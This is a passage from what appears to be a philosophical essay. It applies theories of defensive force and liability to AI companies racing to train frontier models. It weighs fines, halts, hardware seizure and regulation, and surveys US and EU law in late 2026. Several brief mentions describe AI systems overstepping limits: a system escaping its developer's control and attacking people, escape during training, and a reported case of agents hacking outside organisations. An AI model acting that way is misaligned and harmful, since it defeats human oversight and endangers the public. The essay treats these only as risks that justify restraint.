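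A very small risk can also be judged either person by person or in total. If an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, each of us runs the kind of risk people readily accept for a long car journey. Across about eight billion people, however, that amounts to some 8,000 expected deaths. People who consider each person's claim separately will find the risk tolerable, but those who add up the harms, as we do when comparing lesser evils, may not.

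The uncertainty is a much stronger objection to some kinds of resistance than to others. If the probability of disaster is 5 per cent, then in nineteen cases out of twenty a person who attacks the staff to stop a run would be harming people who were not going to cause a catastrophe. A regulator who delays the run would be wrong just as often, but the losses would be time and money, which a government can compensate. A low probability of a terrible harm can therefore justify a legal order without justifying violence. The next section discusses how much force is proportionate to a given probability.

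A developer that says it must race because careless rivals could cause a catastrophe can't consistently argue that the evidence of danger is too ambiguous to justify restraining it, because both claims depend on the same kind of evidence. If that evidence is good enough to justify imposing risks on strangers, it should be good enough for the strangers to ask a regulator to intervene.

### Arrows, bathwater and blank cartridges

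Even if a training run poses an unjust threat, many people in the company contribute to it. Montague denies that organisations act at all, because an abstract entity has no beliefs or desires. On his view, "the company trained a model" is shorthand for saying that certain people trained it together. Someone who rejects this view can hold that the company itself is liable to lose its money or licence. But physical force can only be used against individuals, and their contributions vary greatly.

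In a case called Arrows, Annabel makes arrows, Annika dips them in poison, and Andy shoots them at a victim. Some philosophers hold that only people who threaten someone directly can be liable to be killed, which would exempt both women. Few people would accept that result, so defenders of the view add that liability extends to anyone who works with the direct threatener. Others hold that people further back in the causal chain can be liable, but only under stricter conditions.

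The direct-threat view fits AI particularly badly. If an AI system escapes its developer's control and attacks people, the system poses the threat directly and every human involved does so only indirectly. The view would then exempt the chief executive from liability as well as the cleaner, unless we count those who set the system running as direct threateners.

McMahan gives two examples that suggest a better test. A government lawyer who invents specious arguments for the legality of torture can be liable for the torture that follows, even if he does not carry it out. A murderer's mother is not liable for her son's crimes, even though he would not have existed without her. McMahan doesn't say exactly which causal connections make one person responsible for what another does, but the lawyer's arguments helped to bring about the torturer's act, while the mother did nothing comparable. A researcher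 who tells her executives that a run is safe when the tests suggest otherwise resembles the lawyer, while her old physics teacher is more like the mother.

Small contributions raise a different problem. In a case called Bathtub, a man holds his victim down in a bathtub while 110 helpers, paid $20 each, pour in a litre of water apiece. A hundred litres is enough to drown her, so no single helper makes a difference to whether she dies. Yet the victim may surely kill at least one of them if she must do so to escape. However, several writers, including Cécile Fabre, argue that most civilians contribute too little to an unjust war to be liable to be killed. Other philosophers doubt whether causal contributions come in degrees, or whether the degree matters morally if they do.

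These judgements about civilians and helpers may not conflict. The helpers know what the water is for and could refuse to take part at a cost of $20. Taxpayers in a country at war usually have no such choice. Similarly, a researcher who knowingly designs the methods that make a model dangerous is closer to the helpers than the accountant who processes her expenses is. An investor who put up the $2,200 for the bathtub would be more clearly liable than anyone who poured. But someone whose pension fund happens to own shares in an AI company is closer to the taxpayers.

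In Firing Squad, five riflemen are about to execute a prisoner wrongfully. Only one rifle holds real bullets, so four of the men contribute nothing to the threat, but none of them knows which rifle is loaded with bullets. The prisoner can escape by shooting any one of them, because the others will run. It is hard to believe that he would need a much better reason to shoot a man whose rifle holds blanks than to shoot the man with bullets. One explanation is that all five are trying to kill him.

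Suppose there are five racing laboratories, one of them will lose control of its system, and nobody can tell which. The case looks similar, but the laboratories aren't trying to kill anyone, so attempted killing can't explain why the four whose systems would have been harmless are liable. They aren't a squad either, since each would be glad to see the others fail. If those four are liable, it must be because each made the race faster and so helped to push the fifth into carelessness. That is a real causal contribution, but it is much harder to measure than a litre of water.

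Some philosophers would instead allow force against one threatener to stop another. In one of Victor Tadros's cases, Evelyn and Fred each hire a killer to murder Wayne, who can survive only by using each of them as a shield against the killer the other hired. Most people think he may do so. If they are right, a government might make one racing laboratory pay for defences against another's system. But it is hard to allow this without also making people liable for dangers they had no connection to.

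Saba Bazargan argues that taking part can make someone liable even without any causal contribution. In his example, Bob is the lookout for a gang of bank robbers but falls asleep at his post, and the gang would have gone ahead without him. When they threaten to kill a witness, a passer-by can save her only by shooting Bob, which will make the others flee. Bazargan thinks Bob is liable because he intended to do his part in the robbery. This could cover researchers whose particular work adds nothing to the danger, but who mean to help build the model. But robbery is already a crime before anyone threatens the witness, while building an AI model need not be wrong at all. And someone who joins a laboratory to make its systems safer is more like a man who goes along with the gang to get the hostages out.

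Montague sets a more demanding condition. In one of his cases, a woman is about to refuel an aggressor's tank because she too wants the victim dead. She and the aggressor act jointly, because both want the same result, each believes the other wants it, and each expects it to follow if both do their part. Defenders may then kill as many of the joint aggressors as they must to save the victim. Hardly anyone in AI meets this condition for a catastrophe. Chip suppliers and engineers build models together, but the suppliers want money and the engineers hope that nobody will be hurt.

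The table assumes that a training run poses an unjust threat, that nobody has a justification, and that everyone listed knows of the danger. "Liable" means liable to some defensive force, such as losing a contract, but not necessarily to violence.

| Contributor | If only direct threateners and those who work with them are liable | If only large contributors are liable | If taking part is enough |
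|---|---|---|---|
| Executives who order the run | Liable, if ordering it counts as posing the threat | Liable | Liable |
| Researchers who carry it out | Liable, because they work with the executives | Leading designers liable, most others not | Liable if they share the aim of building the model |
| Investors | Not liable unless they help to direct the work | Major backers liable, small shareholders not | Not liable if they only hope for a return |
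| Chip suppliers | Not liable if they only sell the chips | Liable, since a run needs a great many chips | Not liable if they only sell the chips |

Under McMahan's rule that an indivisible burden should fall on the most responsible person, the executives, who decide whether to race, would bear it before the researchers, who mostly decide whether to stay. Chip suppliers are the hardest to place because they contribute a great deal without sharing the developer's aims. They may be liable on another basis, since some philosophers think that a person who could easily have prevented a harm, and didn't, can be made to bear some of the burden of averting it. A supplier that could have kept its chips out of a reckless laboratory at little expense would be in that position.

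### "Someone else would do it"

People at every level of this chain can be liable even if someone else would train the model, do the research or sell the chips in their place. Each of the 110 helpers can truthfully say that the victim would have drowned without his help. If that protected one helper, it would protect them all, and the victim would have no right to resist anyone filling the bath. Whether removing one person would reduce the danger does matter to whether force would work, which the discussion of private violence takes up.

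"Someone else would do it worse" is a better reply, because a developer who gives it claims to be preventing harm. In the two-laboratory example, a developer whose place would go to an equally dangerous rival prevents only as much danger as it causes, while a lesser-evil justification requires it to prevent far more. The developer therefore has to show that the rival would be much more dangerous. The same is true of a researcher who stays in her job because her successor would be less careful. She may be right, and if so she is doing some good, but only as long as she works more carefully than the successor would.

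For a chip supplier, the reply depends on whether the developer could buy equally good chips elsewhere. If it could, refusing to sell would lose the supplier revenue without making anyone safer, so it is understandable that it sells. But this objection applies only when a supplier refuses alone. If a rule stopped every supplier from selling to a reckless developer, the developer could not buy the chips elsewhere.

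## How much force may be used against an excused threatener?

If the pedestrian on the crossing can stop the coerced driver by shooting out a tyre, he may not shoot her in the head. Even if a racer is liable to some defensive force, that doesn't settle whether the public may fine it, halt its work or take away its computers. A racer with a good excuse may also have a claim to gentler treatment than a malicious company would get.

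### Narrow and wide proportionality

In 1984 Bernard Goetz shot four men on the New York subway after they crowded round him and demanded money. McMahan, in *Self-Defense Against Morally Innocent Threats*, uses the shooting to distinguish two kinds of excess. The men were liable to some defensive harm, but Goetz seems to have harmed them more than the threat warranted. If so, he breached *narrow proportionality*, the limit on harm to people who are liable to it. He also fired in an enclosed carriage and endangered passengers who had threatened nobody, which breached *wide proportionality*, the limit on harm to people who are not liable.

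Narrow proportionality permits much more than wide proportionality does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it seems proportionate for the victim of a murderous gang to kill a large number of them, but killing one bystander requires saving considerably more than one life. In *Proportionality in Defensive Harm*, Quong (2013) imagines 1,000 attackers who each press a button to kill the same victim. She can press a button of her own that kills them all. He thinks all of them are liable to be killed, however many there are. Many philosophers find it hard to accept that there is no limit, especially when the attackers are not fully to blame. Quong replies that so many deaths may be a reason not to press the button, but none of the attackers could complain of being wronged.

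Measures against a company usually harm both people who are liable to defensive harm and people who are not. If a government halts a training run, the executives who ordered it lose money, and narrow proportionality limits how much they may lose. Wide proportionality limits the harm to people such as the receptionist who loses her job and the patients who wait longer for a drug. The danger averted must be much greater than the harm to them, whatever the executives have done.

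### Does an excuse lower the ceiling?

Suppose a morally innocent man is about to break your arm. You can escape all harm by breaking both his arms, or you can break only one of them and suffer a broken finger. McMahan thinks you may break both arms of a fully culpable attacker, but that you arguably ought to accept the broken finger if the attacker is innocent. On his view, the less responsible a person is for a threat, the less harm he is liable to suffer. Saba Bazargan holds a similar view.

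Duress is one of the excuses McMahan has in mind. In 1994 he doubted that it could excuse a killing completely, but here he allows that someone forced at gunpoint to kill an innocent person may be blameless. A threatener's innocence might entitle her to gentler treatment if she were threatening a broken arm. If the pedestrian must either kill her or die, the harm can't be divided between them, and McMahan reports the common view that her innocence then makes no difference.

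Quong denies that an excuse lowers the limit on defensive force. In his case Muggings, described in the encyclopedia entry, Dave decides to mug someone violently and has no excuse. Eric threatens to do exactly the same to somebody else, but other people have mildly coerced him. Quong finds it counterintuitive that the same force could be proportionate against Dave but not against Eric. It does seem odd to tell Eric's victim that she must put up with more because others had pressured him.

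In an example from Quong's 2013 paper, Albert threatens to break Betty's arm, a harm of 30 units, and she can stop him only by inflicting 90 units on him. Suppose she may inflict up to 90 units on a fully responsible attacker, but only 80 on Albert because he is under duress. Stopping him would then inflict 10 units to which he isn't liable, so Betty must let him break her arm and suffer 30 units herself.

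McMahan can answer that the ideal division is often impossible. If one person is 90 per cent responsible for a harm that can't be divided, and another is 10 per cent responsible, the closest to a fair division is for the first to bear it all. He adds that the second may then owe the first compensation for a tenth of the harm. Quong finds this puzzling, because someone liable to a harm isn't wronged by it and so shouldn't be owed compensation. A better answer may be to combine two justifications. Betty may inflict 80 units because Albert is liable to them, and the other 10 because they are a lesser evil than her 30. Albert could then claim compensation for the 10, as people harmed on lesser-evil grounds usually can.

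Another of Quong's objections is harder to meet. Betty is frightened too, so if Albert's duress reduces the force she may use, it is unclear why her own duress doesn't increase it. Quong argues that excuses don't alter anyone's rights, so Albert's excuse shouldn't reduce Betty's right to defend herself.

This seems right when the victim must either use the force or submit. But the victim in McMahan's case has an intermediate option, and the attacker is entirely innocent, whereas Eric has been only mildly coerced. One can consistently hold that a victim is never obliged to submit because her attacker has an excuse, but that she may be obliged to accept a small harm to spare a completely excused attacker a much larger one.

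### What sets the ceiling if blame does not?

On Quong's account, how much force a defender may use depends on the stringency of the threatened right, meaning how hard it would be to justify infringing it. Stringency depends on how the right protects its holder's moral status, how severe the harm would be and how the attacker would cause it. According to the 2013 paper, a defender may do somewhat more harm than the attacker threatens, because equal harms would not be morally equal. An attacker who breaks someone's arm both harms and wrongs her, while a defender who breaks the attacker's arm only harms him.

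*Quong on Proportionality in Self-defense and the “Stringency Principle”* criticizes a later version of this principle, which equates the permitted force with the stringency of the right. It offers a counterexample and objects that Quong assumes a way of measuring stringency without arguing for it.

On Quong's account, less force may be used against a racer than against the driver at gunpoint, because the racer doesn't mean to hurt anyone. Quong compares a man who pushes rocks down a hill to break a woman's leg with a man who carelessly dislodges them on a walk. The harm is the same, but a bystander may use more force against the man who pushes the rocks, in part because he means to hit her. Less force is likewise proportionate against racers than against people who intend the same harm, whether the racers are excused by intense pressure or merely greedy.

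On McMahan's account the excuse matters, and sharing the harm is easier with a company than with an attacker on the street. Unlike a death, a financial loss can be divided, and someone else can reimburse it later. Suppose that halting a training run costs a developer $3 billion and that pressure from rivals removes a third of its responsibility. The government may still halt the run if nothing milder will work, but the developer has a case for recovering $1 billion. The rivals who created the pressure are the obvious ones to pay, perhaps through a levy on all frontier developers. Since each racer also puts pressure on the others, each would be paying into the same fund that compensated it.

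### Necessity and the chance of success

Proportionate force can still be wrong if something milder would work. In deciding which means is mildest, harm to a liable person counts for less than harm to someone who isn't liable. In a case from the encyclopedia entry, a victim can escape a murderer by pushing him off a ledge, which will break his leg, or by jumping off it, which will break her own arm. She may push him, even though a broken leg is the greater harm.

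The chance of success matters too. Suppose that killing an attacker gives the victim a 90 per cent chance of survival and breaking his arm gives her 10 per cent. Most people would accept that killing him is necessary, but many would hesitate if breaking his arm gave her a 70 per cent chance. On the traditional understanding of necessity, killing him is necessary in both cases, because a defender must choose the milder means only if it is at least as likely to work.

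In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan rejects the traditional understanding. He thinks a defender must choose the means with "the morally best trade-off between the harm prevented and the harm caused". He treats the mildest effective option as the default and asks what the harsher one would add. Suppose a victim can either kill her would-be murderer and escape unhurt, or disable him harmlessly and suffer a painful bruise. Disabling him would save her life, so killing him would only spare her the bruise, and nobody may kill to avoid a bruise.

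Under this method, the question raised by the earlier figures is whether the victim may kill to raise her chance of survival from 70 to 90 per cent. Perhaps she may if her attacker is a determined murderer. McMahan considers a much smaller gain in his case Paraplegia, in which a man who is only slightly to blame for his negligence will paralyse a woman unless she acts. Killing him is certain to prevent this, and a harmless measure has a 99.9 per cent chance of doing so. McMahan thinks it would be wrong to kill him for the extra 0.1 percentage points.

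### Does unnecessary force wrong the attacker?

A gunman chases his victim to the edge of a cliff, not knowing that she has a parachute and could jump to safety at little risk. She shoots him instead. Philosophers agree that she shouldn't have but disagree about whether she wronged him.

Internalists, including McMahan, hold that people are liable only to necessary harm, so on their view she wronged him. This seems to imply that the gunman could have shot back, although he started the fight. McMahan replies that the gunman's greater responsibility limits what he may do. He might knock the gun from her hand, but he may not kill her, and if he survives he can claim compensation for only part of his losses.

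Externalists hold that the gunman lost his right not to be shot when he attacked her, whether or not shooting him was necessary. On their view, she acted wrongly by shooting him unnecessarily, but she did not wrong him. This is harder to accept about the homeowner who mistakes his visitor for a murderer. If the visitor can escape by stepping aside but kills him anyway, the homeowner is surely wronged.

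Joanna Firth and Jonathan Quong take a middle position. They agree that attackers forfeit their ordinary rights against harm, but they think nobody can forfeit the humanitarian right not to suffer serious harm that others could avoid inflicting without much sacrifice. This right rests on urgent human needs. *Firth and Quong on Liability to Defensive Harm* argues that the distinction between the two kinds of right is spurious.

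The dispute matters if a government seizes a racer's computers when a temporary halt would have been enough. On McMahan's view, the government wrongs the company's owners, who can claim some compensation. An externalist would say that the government shouldn't have seized the computers but didn't wrong the liable owners. Firth and Quong's humanitarian right does little for the owners, because few of them urgently need a data centre. It would protect an engineer from being beaten up when a court order would stop the work.

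### Must the public wait until the danger is imminent?

The law normally permits defensive force only when an attack is under way or about to begin, a requirement called *imminence*. A training run that may lead to disaster years later does not seem to meet it.

Some people think imminence matters only as a proxy for necessity. While an attack is still far off, there is usually something milder to do, such as leaving, calling the police or talking to the attacker. When there is no milder option, waiting serves no purpose. Suppose a kidnapper tells his prisoner he will kill her on Friday. On Monday he falls asleep beside his gun, and she knows she will not get another chance. It would be cruel to tell her to wait until Friday.

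Montague makes a similar point with a man in a tank who will attack as soon as he sees his victim. A third party can save her only by firing before the attack begins. Montague thinks the third party may fire, because the killing is otherwise inevitable even though it isn't imminent.

Others think imminence matters in itself. The man in the tank might change his mind, and firing early treats his choice as already made. He also hasn't yet done what would make him liable. And if private citizens may use force against distant dangers, each of them will act on their own prediction of what other people will do. Limiting them to emergencies leaves those predictions to courts and officials, who can hear both sides.

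If imminence matters only as a sign that force is necessary, people may act against a harm that is years away when this is their last good chance to stop it. They must show that it is the last good chance, because waiting can bring test results or an agreement between rivals. Anyone who acts early gives up what she would have learned by waiting.

If imminence matters in itself, the public may have to wait even when waiting is dangerous. But the attack may only need to be under way, even if the harm comes later. A person who pours a slow poison into a reservoir is attacking the town now, though nobody will fall ill for a month. A training run resembles the poisoning if the run itself creates the danger, for example because the system might escape during training. If somebody must still decide to release the model, the run is more like loading a gun, which is preparation for an attack.

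The worries about private judgement also do not apply to a government that acts through law. For example, it may forbid people to store dynamite in their cellars long before anyone lights a fuse. An independent imminence requirement therefore restricts private force far more than it restricts legal orders.

### A ladder of means against a racer

Suppose a racing company is about to start a training run with a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people, so the expected number of deaths is 10,000 if nobody intervenes. A government has four options. It can order the company to disclose its safety tests to outside evaluators, threaten a fine if the run goes ahead, halt this one run, or seize the company's hardware. The figures are invented.

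| Measure | Cost to the developer | Cost to people who aren't liable | Share of the danger removed | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure order | $10 million | Almost none | 10% | 1,000 |
| Fine | $1 billion | Almost none | 20% | 2,000 |
| Halt to one training run | $3 billion | $1 billion | 70% | 7,000 |
| Seizure of hardware | $30 billion | $10 billion | 75% | 7,500 |

Suppose also that this government normally spends up to $10 million to prevent one expected death. McMahan's method is to start with the disclosure order and work out what each harsher measure adds. The fine prevents another 1,000 expected deaths for about $1 million each, so it is better than the disclosure order. The halt prevents 5,000 more than the fine at about $600,000 each, so it is better still. Seizure prevents only 500 more than the halt and costs another $36 billion, or $72 million for each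 additional death prevented. Even if we ignored the developer's losses, the cost to everyone else would be $18 million for each of those deaths. Seizure is therefore unnecessary, although it is the most effective measure.

The result changes if the halt would remove only 40 per cent of the danger, perhaps because the company could restart the run in secret. Seizure would then avert 3,500 more expected deaths than the halt, at a cost of about $10.3 million per death averted, which is just over the limit. If the government counts the developer's losses at half their value because the developer is liable, the cost falls to about $6.4 million, which is within the limit. On McMahan's view, an excuse makes the developer less liable, so its losses should count for more, and a good enough excuse could rule out seizing its hardware. On Quong's view, the same discount applies to an excused racer as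 to a reckless one.

McMahan warns that comparing options in pairs can mislead, because a consideration may matter between two options but not between others. Pairwise comparison can also lead us to overlook combinations of options. Suppose outside tests would find a problem in one run out of ten and never miss a dangerous one. The government could order disclosure first and halt the run only after a bad result. This would protect the public as well as an immediate halt would, with about a tenth of the expected burden, provided the tests come before the dangerous part of the run.

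The share of the danger that force removes also depends on what the other racers will do. In McMahan's case Two Murderers, a woman has one bullet and can kill the first of two men who are independently about to murder her. The second will kill her a moment later. McMahan thinks killing the first man is disproportionate, because it gains her only a moment of life. Helen Frowe disagrees, since the woman does prevent that man from killing her. If McMahan is right, halting one developer is worth only a month's delay if a rival would cause the same disaster a month later. On Frowe's view, the force may still be proportionate, but the public would be hardly any safer.

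If restraining either of two companies would calm the race, necessity favours the less harmful measure. The encyclopedia entry describes a victim whom two people attack separately. Disabling one requires 10 units of harm, disabling the other requires 20, and either act will scare off the remaining attacker. The victim should disable the first, even though both are equally to blame. A government could therefore have good reason to halt the smaller of two dangerous runs, even if the smaller company thought this unfair.

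Governments may also be to blame for having few mild ways to stop a developer. Someone who destroys his Taser just before an attack, so that he can defend himself only with a gun, doesn't seem to satisfy the necessity requirement. Jonas Haeg thinks such past choices don't matter when the attacker is culpable, but do make defence harder to justify when he isn't. If so, a government that had abolished its own team of evaluators would find it harder to justify seizing a blameless racer's hardware than a reckless one's. But the rest of the public had no part in that decision, and it seems harsh to leave them unprotected because of it.

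### Do the stakes swamp every limit?

If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive instead of a million, the expected number of deaths rises to 80 million. Seizure would then avert 4 million more deaths than a halt, at about $9,000 for each additional death averted. If the government should simply multiply the probability by the harm, almost any measure that slightly improved the odds would seem worth taking, including violence.

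This argument is partly right. Wide proportionality compares the harm to people who aren't liable with the good achieved, so a greater danger justifies greater harm. If seizing hardware were the only way to stop an otherwise certain disaster, few people would object to the $40 billion cost.

But high stakes also multiply the harm that a measure may do. Suppose there is one chance in ten that seizure would drive the work to a less careful rival and double the danger. With a million lives at stake, this adds 1,000 expected deaths, so seizure averts 6,500 and the halt still averts 7,000. With eight billion lives at stake, every figure is 8,000 times as large, and the halt is still better. The side effects of drastic measures are also the hardest to predict, and higher stakes don't make them easier to predict.

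Multiplying probability by harm also gives tiny probabilities enormous influence. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone amounts to eight expected deaths, and far more if we count the people who would otherwise be born later. Almost any action might have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing or preventing a catastrophe, and nobody can measure such a probability. If this calculation alone determined how much force is permissible, anyone could justify force by imagining a larger disaster. Racers could justify racing the same way, by describing a catastrophe that staying ahead might prevent. Probabilities backed by evidence, such as test results or a record of accidents, should therefore count for much more than guesses.

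Multiplying also leaves out who would suffer the harm and why. In another of McMahan's cases, a man tries to kill a woman by pinching her, because he reasonably but wrongly believes that she is a haemophiliac and will bleed to death. She can prevent the pinch only by killing him. McMahan thinks she may not kill him, because he threatens only a moment's pain. If even a would-be murderer isn't liable to be killed for a harm he won't cause, an engineer whose run would have ended harmlessly surely isn't. If the danger is 1 per cent, killing the engineer would be a mistake 99 times out of 100.

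Supporters of the multiplication can reply that they would accept making that mistake 99 times to prevent eight billion deaths once. Someone who compares individuals one at a time will answer that the engineer would lose her life, while each other person would become at most 1 per cent safer. Philosophers have not settled which comparison is right, but halting a training run kills nobody, so it doesn't require anyone to choose between them.

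## May governments use regulation, court orders and sanctions against an excused developer?

A government that halts a training run doesn't have to show that the developer deserves it, because governments fairly often restrain people who are not to blame. In 1907 health officials in New York confined Mary Mallon, a cook who had passed typhoid to several families without feeling ill herself. People still argue about whether the officials treated her too harshly, but few think they had to convict her of a crime first. Aviation regulators likewise ground a type of aircraft after a crash, even before investigators know whether anyone was careless.

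### Restraining people without condemning them

The driver acting at gunpoint has an excuse that counts against punishing her afterwards but not against stopping her now. Duress matters at her trial because it is unfair to condemn someone for failing to do what hardly anyone could have done. But a police officer who can drop a barrier across the road as she accelerates only needs to know whether she will hit the pedestrian, and the threat to her makes the car no less dangerous to him.

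A developer's duress may even strengthen the case for blocking its work directly. Jeremy Bentham thought it pointless to punish people who act under the threat of something worse than the punishment, because the law's threat can't outweigh the other one. If he was right, a modest fine won't deter a developer that truly believes stopping would ruin it. A government that accepts the plea of duress then has more reason to refuse a licence or obtain an injunction.

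The threat of a fine prevents harm, but collecting the fine after the company has raced looks like punishment. An honest plea of duress is a reason to reduce the fine, but if governments always did so, the threat would soon stop deterring companies. It may be best to issue orders first and fine only companies that disobey them.

### When the law binds every rival

A rule that effectively binds every developer weakens the excuse of duress, just as a driver can't claim that a gunman forced her to run someone over if the police had already disarmed him. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would lose $20 billion by stopping alone but only $2 billion if all its rivals stopped too. Without a rule, it can cite the $20 billion loss as its excuse. Under a rule that binds everyone, it can cite at most the $2 billion loss, and few people would accept that as a reason to endanger strangers.

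The rule removes the fear of being overtaken but not the temptation to get ahead. A company that secretly carries on while the others obey could gain an enormous lead. A racer whose plea was honest needs inspections that convince it the others have stopped, while one that wanted to win all along also needs the threat of a penalty. Since the government can't tell the two apart in advance, it will have to provide both.

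Companies would find it hard to create such a rule themselves. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that after several leaders publicly backed slowing down, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of illegally restraining competition. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes the same theory, that coordinating a slowdown breaks antitrust law. The suit may fail, but it will still worry companies' lawyers, and a statute requiring everyone to slow down would remove that worry.

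Stopping the racer may also be good for the racer. The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee has argued that people who defend themselves can act partly for their attacker's sake, because it is bad for a person to become someone who has wrongfully killed. The driver at gunpoint, if she is decent, would surely rather be stopped by the barrier than live with what she was about to do. The same may be true of an engineer who dreads what her company is building.

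Brownlee's argument has limits. A company has no conscience to protect, so the benefit goes to the people in it, and some of them would rather have the money. The argument supports gentle measures much better than harsh ones, since shooting the driver to spare her guilt would hardly benefit her. People who restrain others for the others' own good tend to overestimate how grateful those others will be. The argument gives a government a reason to choose measures that the people restrained could later endorse, but it would be a poor reason to restrain anyone who threatened nobody.

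### Careful firms, delayed cures and mistaken regulators

A rule for all frontier developers also restrains those whose work was never dangerous. They are not liable, so the rule needs a lesser-evil justification. Most safety law does the same (a red light stops careful drivers too), and this seems acceptable when the burden is small. A $5 million audit hardly matters to a company about to spend $3 billion on a training run, but it could close a start-up. A threshold that exempts small developers is therefore fairer, provided it is based on danger, so that a small company with a dangerous model is still covered.

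Delay can also cause deaths. Suppose the next model would lead to a treatment that saves 100,000 people a year, and halting the run delays the treatment by six months. Because of the delay, 50,000 more people would die. In the earlier example, halting a run averted 7,000 expected deaths, so the halt would do far more harm than good. Defenders of regulation can't just assume that the benefits are speculative while the dangers are real. They can reply, with some justification, that a six-month halt seldom delays a treatment by six months, because researchers can keep using existing models and clinical trials take years anyway. But the objection succeeds whenever the danger is small and the delayed benefit is large and near.

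Officials also make mistakes and sometimes abuse their power. Some critics of nuclear regulation think that outdated rules kept countries burning coal and that many more people died as a result. Others worry about concentrating power. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, in an August post quoted by Athrappully (2026) in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, called it "inherently problematic" to treat an extreme concentration of power as the only safe path. An agency that decides who may build the most capable systems would hold a lot of power, and a president might use it to reward friends. The usual protections are published reasons, appeal to a court and an expiry date. They slow an agency down, which is a serious drawback if it has only a few weeks to act.

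A training run that was wrongly halted can start again if someone is willing to admit the mistake. This is a reason to err towards halting when the danger is grave, but it becomes weaker each time a temporary halt is renewed.

### Who may act for people who disagree?

Many members of the endangered public would like frontier developers to stop, others want better models as soon as possible, and most have no settled view. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can claim to be defending all of them.

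A bystander normally needs the victim's permission to defend her. Take a case of domestic abuse in which a man is about to hit his partner, and a neighbour could stop him only by breaking his arm. She is an adult, she understands the danger, and she tells the neighbour to stay out of it. Her partner is liable to the force. Even so, many people think that the neighbour should respect her refusal, because the right that he would be protecting is hers. (Some will suspect that the abuse has made her refusal less than free. That is a doubt about whether she has really refused.)

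The question is harder when several victims share one danger. Imagine five people trapped in an elevator with a man who is about to kill them all. A guard can save them only by shooting him. Three want to be saved, and two, who are pacifists, would rather die than have anyone killed on their behalf. The guard can't rescue only the three. It seems wrong to let the two pacifists veto the rescue, since the others would die for a principle they don't hold. Deciding by majority vote doesn't seem right either, because if four were pacifists, the fifth would still have a claim to be rescued.

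Jonathan Parry has proposed, roughly, that protecting people who refuse to be defended counts for less, or not at all, towards justifying force. The guard may therefore shoot, because saving three innocent people from a murderer is easily enough to justify it. But if the shot would also kill a bystander, it may matter a great deal whether he is saving five people or three.

The same method can change the result for AI. In the example where a company might secretly restart a halted run, seizing its hardware cost about $6.4 million per additional expected death averted, counting the owners' losses at half their value. The government's limit was $10 million. If two fifths of the people at risk refused protection, the cost would rise to about $10.7 million, and the seizure would no longer be proportionate. Halting the run in the original example would still be well within the limit.

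However, few opponents of AI regulation are like the pacifists, who say that they would rather die than be protected. Opponents usually say that there is little danger, or that regulation would make it worse. Somebody who thinks that a gun is a toy has not agreed to be shot, and if he is wrong he will probably want to be defended. So his protection still counts, although his disagreement gives the defender a reason to check whether the gun is real.

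Democracies have a better way to settle such a dispute than asking for each person's consent. The political philosopher Jeremy Waldron has stressed that people often need a common policy even though they disagree about what it should be. A training run, for example, can't go ahead only for those who approve of it. If a legislature in which each citizen has an equal say decides the matter, it treats those who lose as equals, which gives them a reason to comply even if they think the decision is mistaken. A private group that imposed the same policy could not give them that reason.

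American voters have shown some interest in deciding. In the November midterms, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. It is hard to infer a policy from the poll, because voters worried about electricity bills and voters worried about extinction could give the same answer.

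Democratic authority has limits. Most of the people a racer endangers live in other countries and have no vote where it works, and children have no vote anywhere. If a legislature permits the work, it can settle what its own citizens may lawfully do about it, but it can't consent to the risk for foreigners. A legislature also doesn't settle anything by failing to act. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills. This left the older laws in place without deciding that racing was acceptable. Governments also have their own stake in the race. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump regards the industry as critical to global competition and an engine for the stock market. A government with such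 a stake may still judge fairly, but the others affected are entitled to ask for a different judge.

### The powers governments have in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest general powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It can demand documents, test a model itself, tell the provider to reduce a serious risk, and have the model restricted or withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

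Under the Act, the Commission may fine a provider only if the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, but it may restrict a model without meeting that condition. A plea that nobody could have done otherwise might therefore help a company resist a fine, but would do little against an order to withdraw its model. It is less clear which models these powers cover. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) links to another Bot Mutiny piece summarising a Euronews report. According to that summary, the EU's AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked outside organisations, and legal experts dispute whether the Act applies. The Act's duties apply to models on the European market, so it is arguable whether they cover an experimental model that never left the laboratory.

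In the United States, the states have been the first to regulate. According to Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, California has required large developers since January 2026 to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the authorities. New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 will require a yearly audit from 2028, in which an independent body checks whether the company does what it promised, and in that respect it is the most demanding of the three. But AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) classes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such laws help people find out about a danger, but somebody else then has to stop it.

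Federal policy rests mainly on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of the leading AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September. It asks companies to commission outside safety checks and track risks while they train and deploy models, but it has no mandatory timeline or sanction, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). A voluntary accord does little about duress, because each signatory can still fear that the others will cheat. The administration has tightened it somewhat. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors. They also describe the administration's current approach as, in effect, approving models before release.

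Three bills in Congress would go further, each creating a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for release, while Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. The bipartisan discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and let them test a model before the company uses it, even internally.

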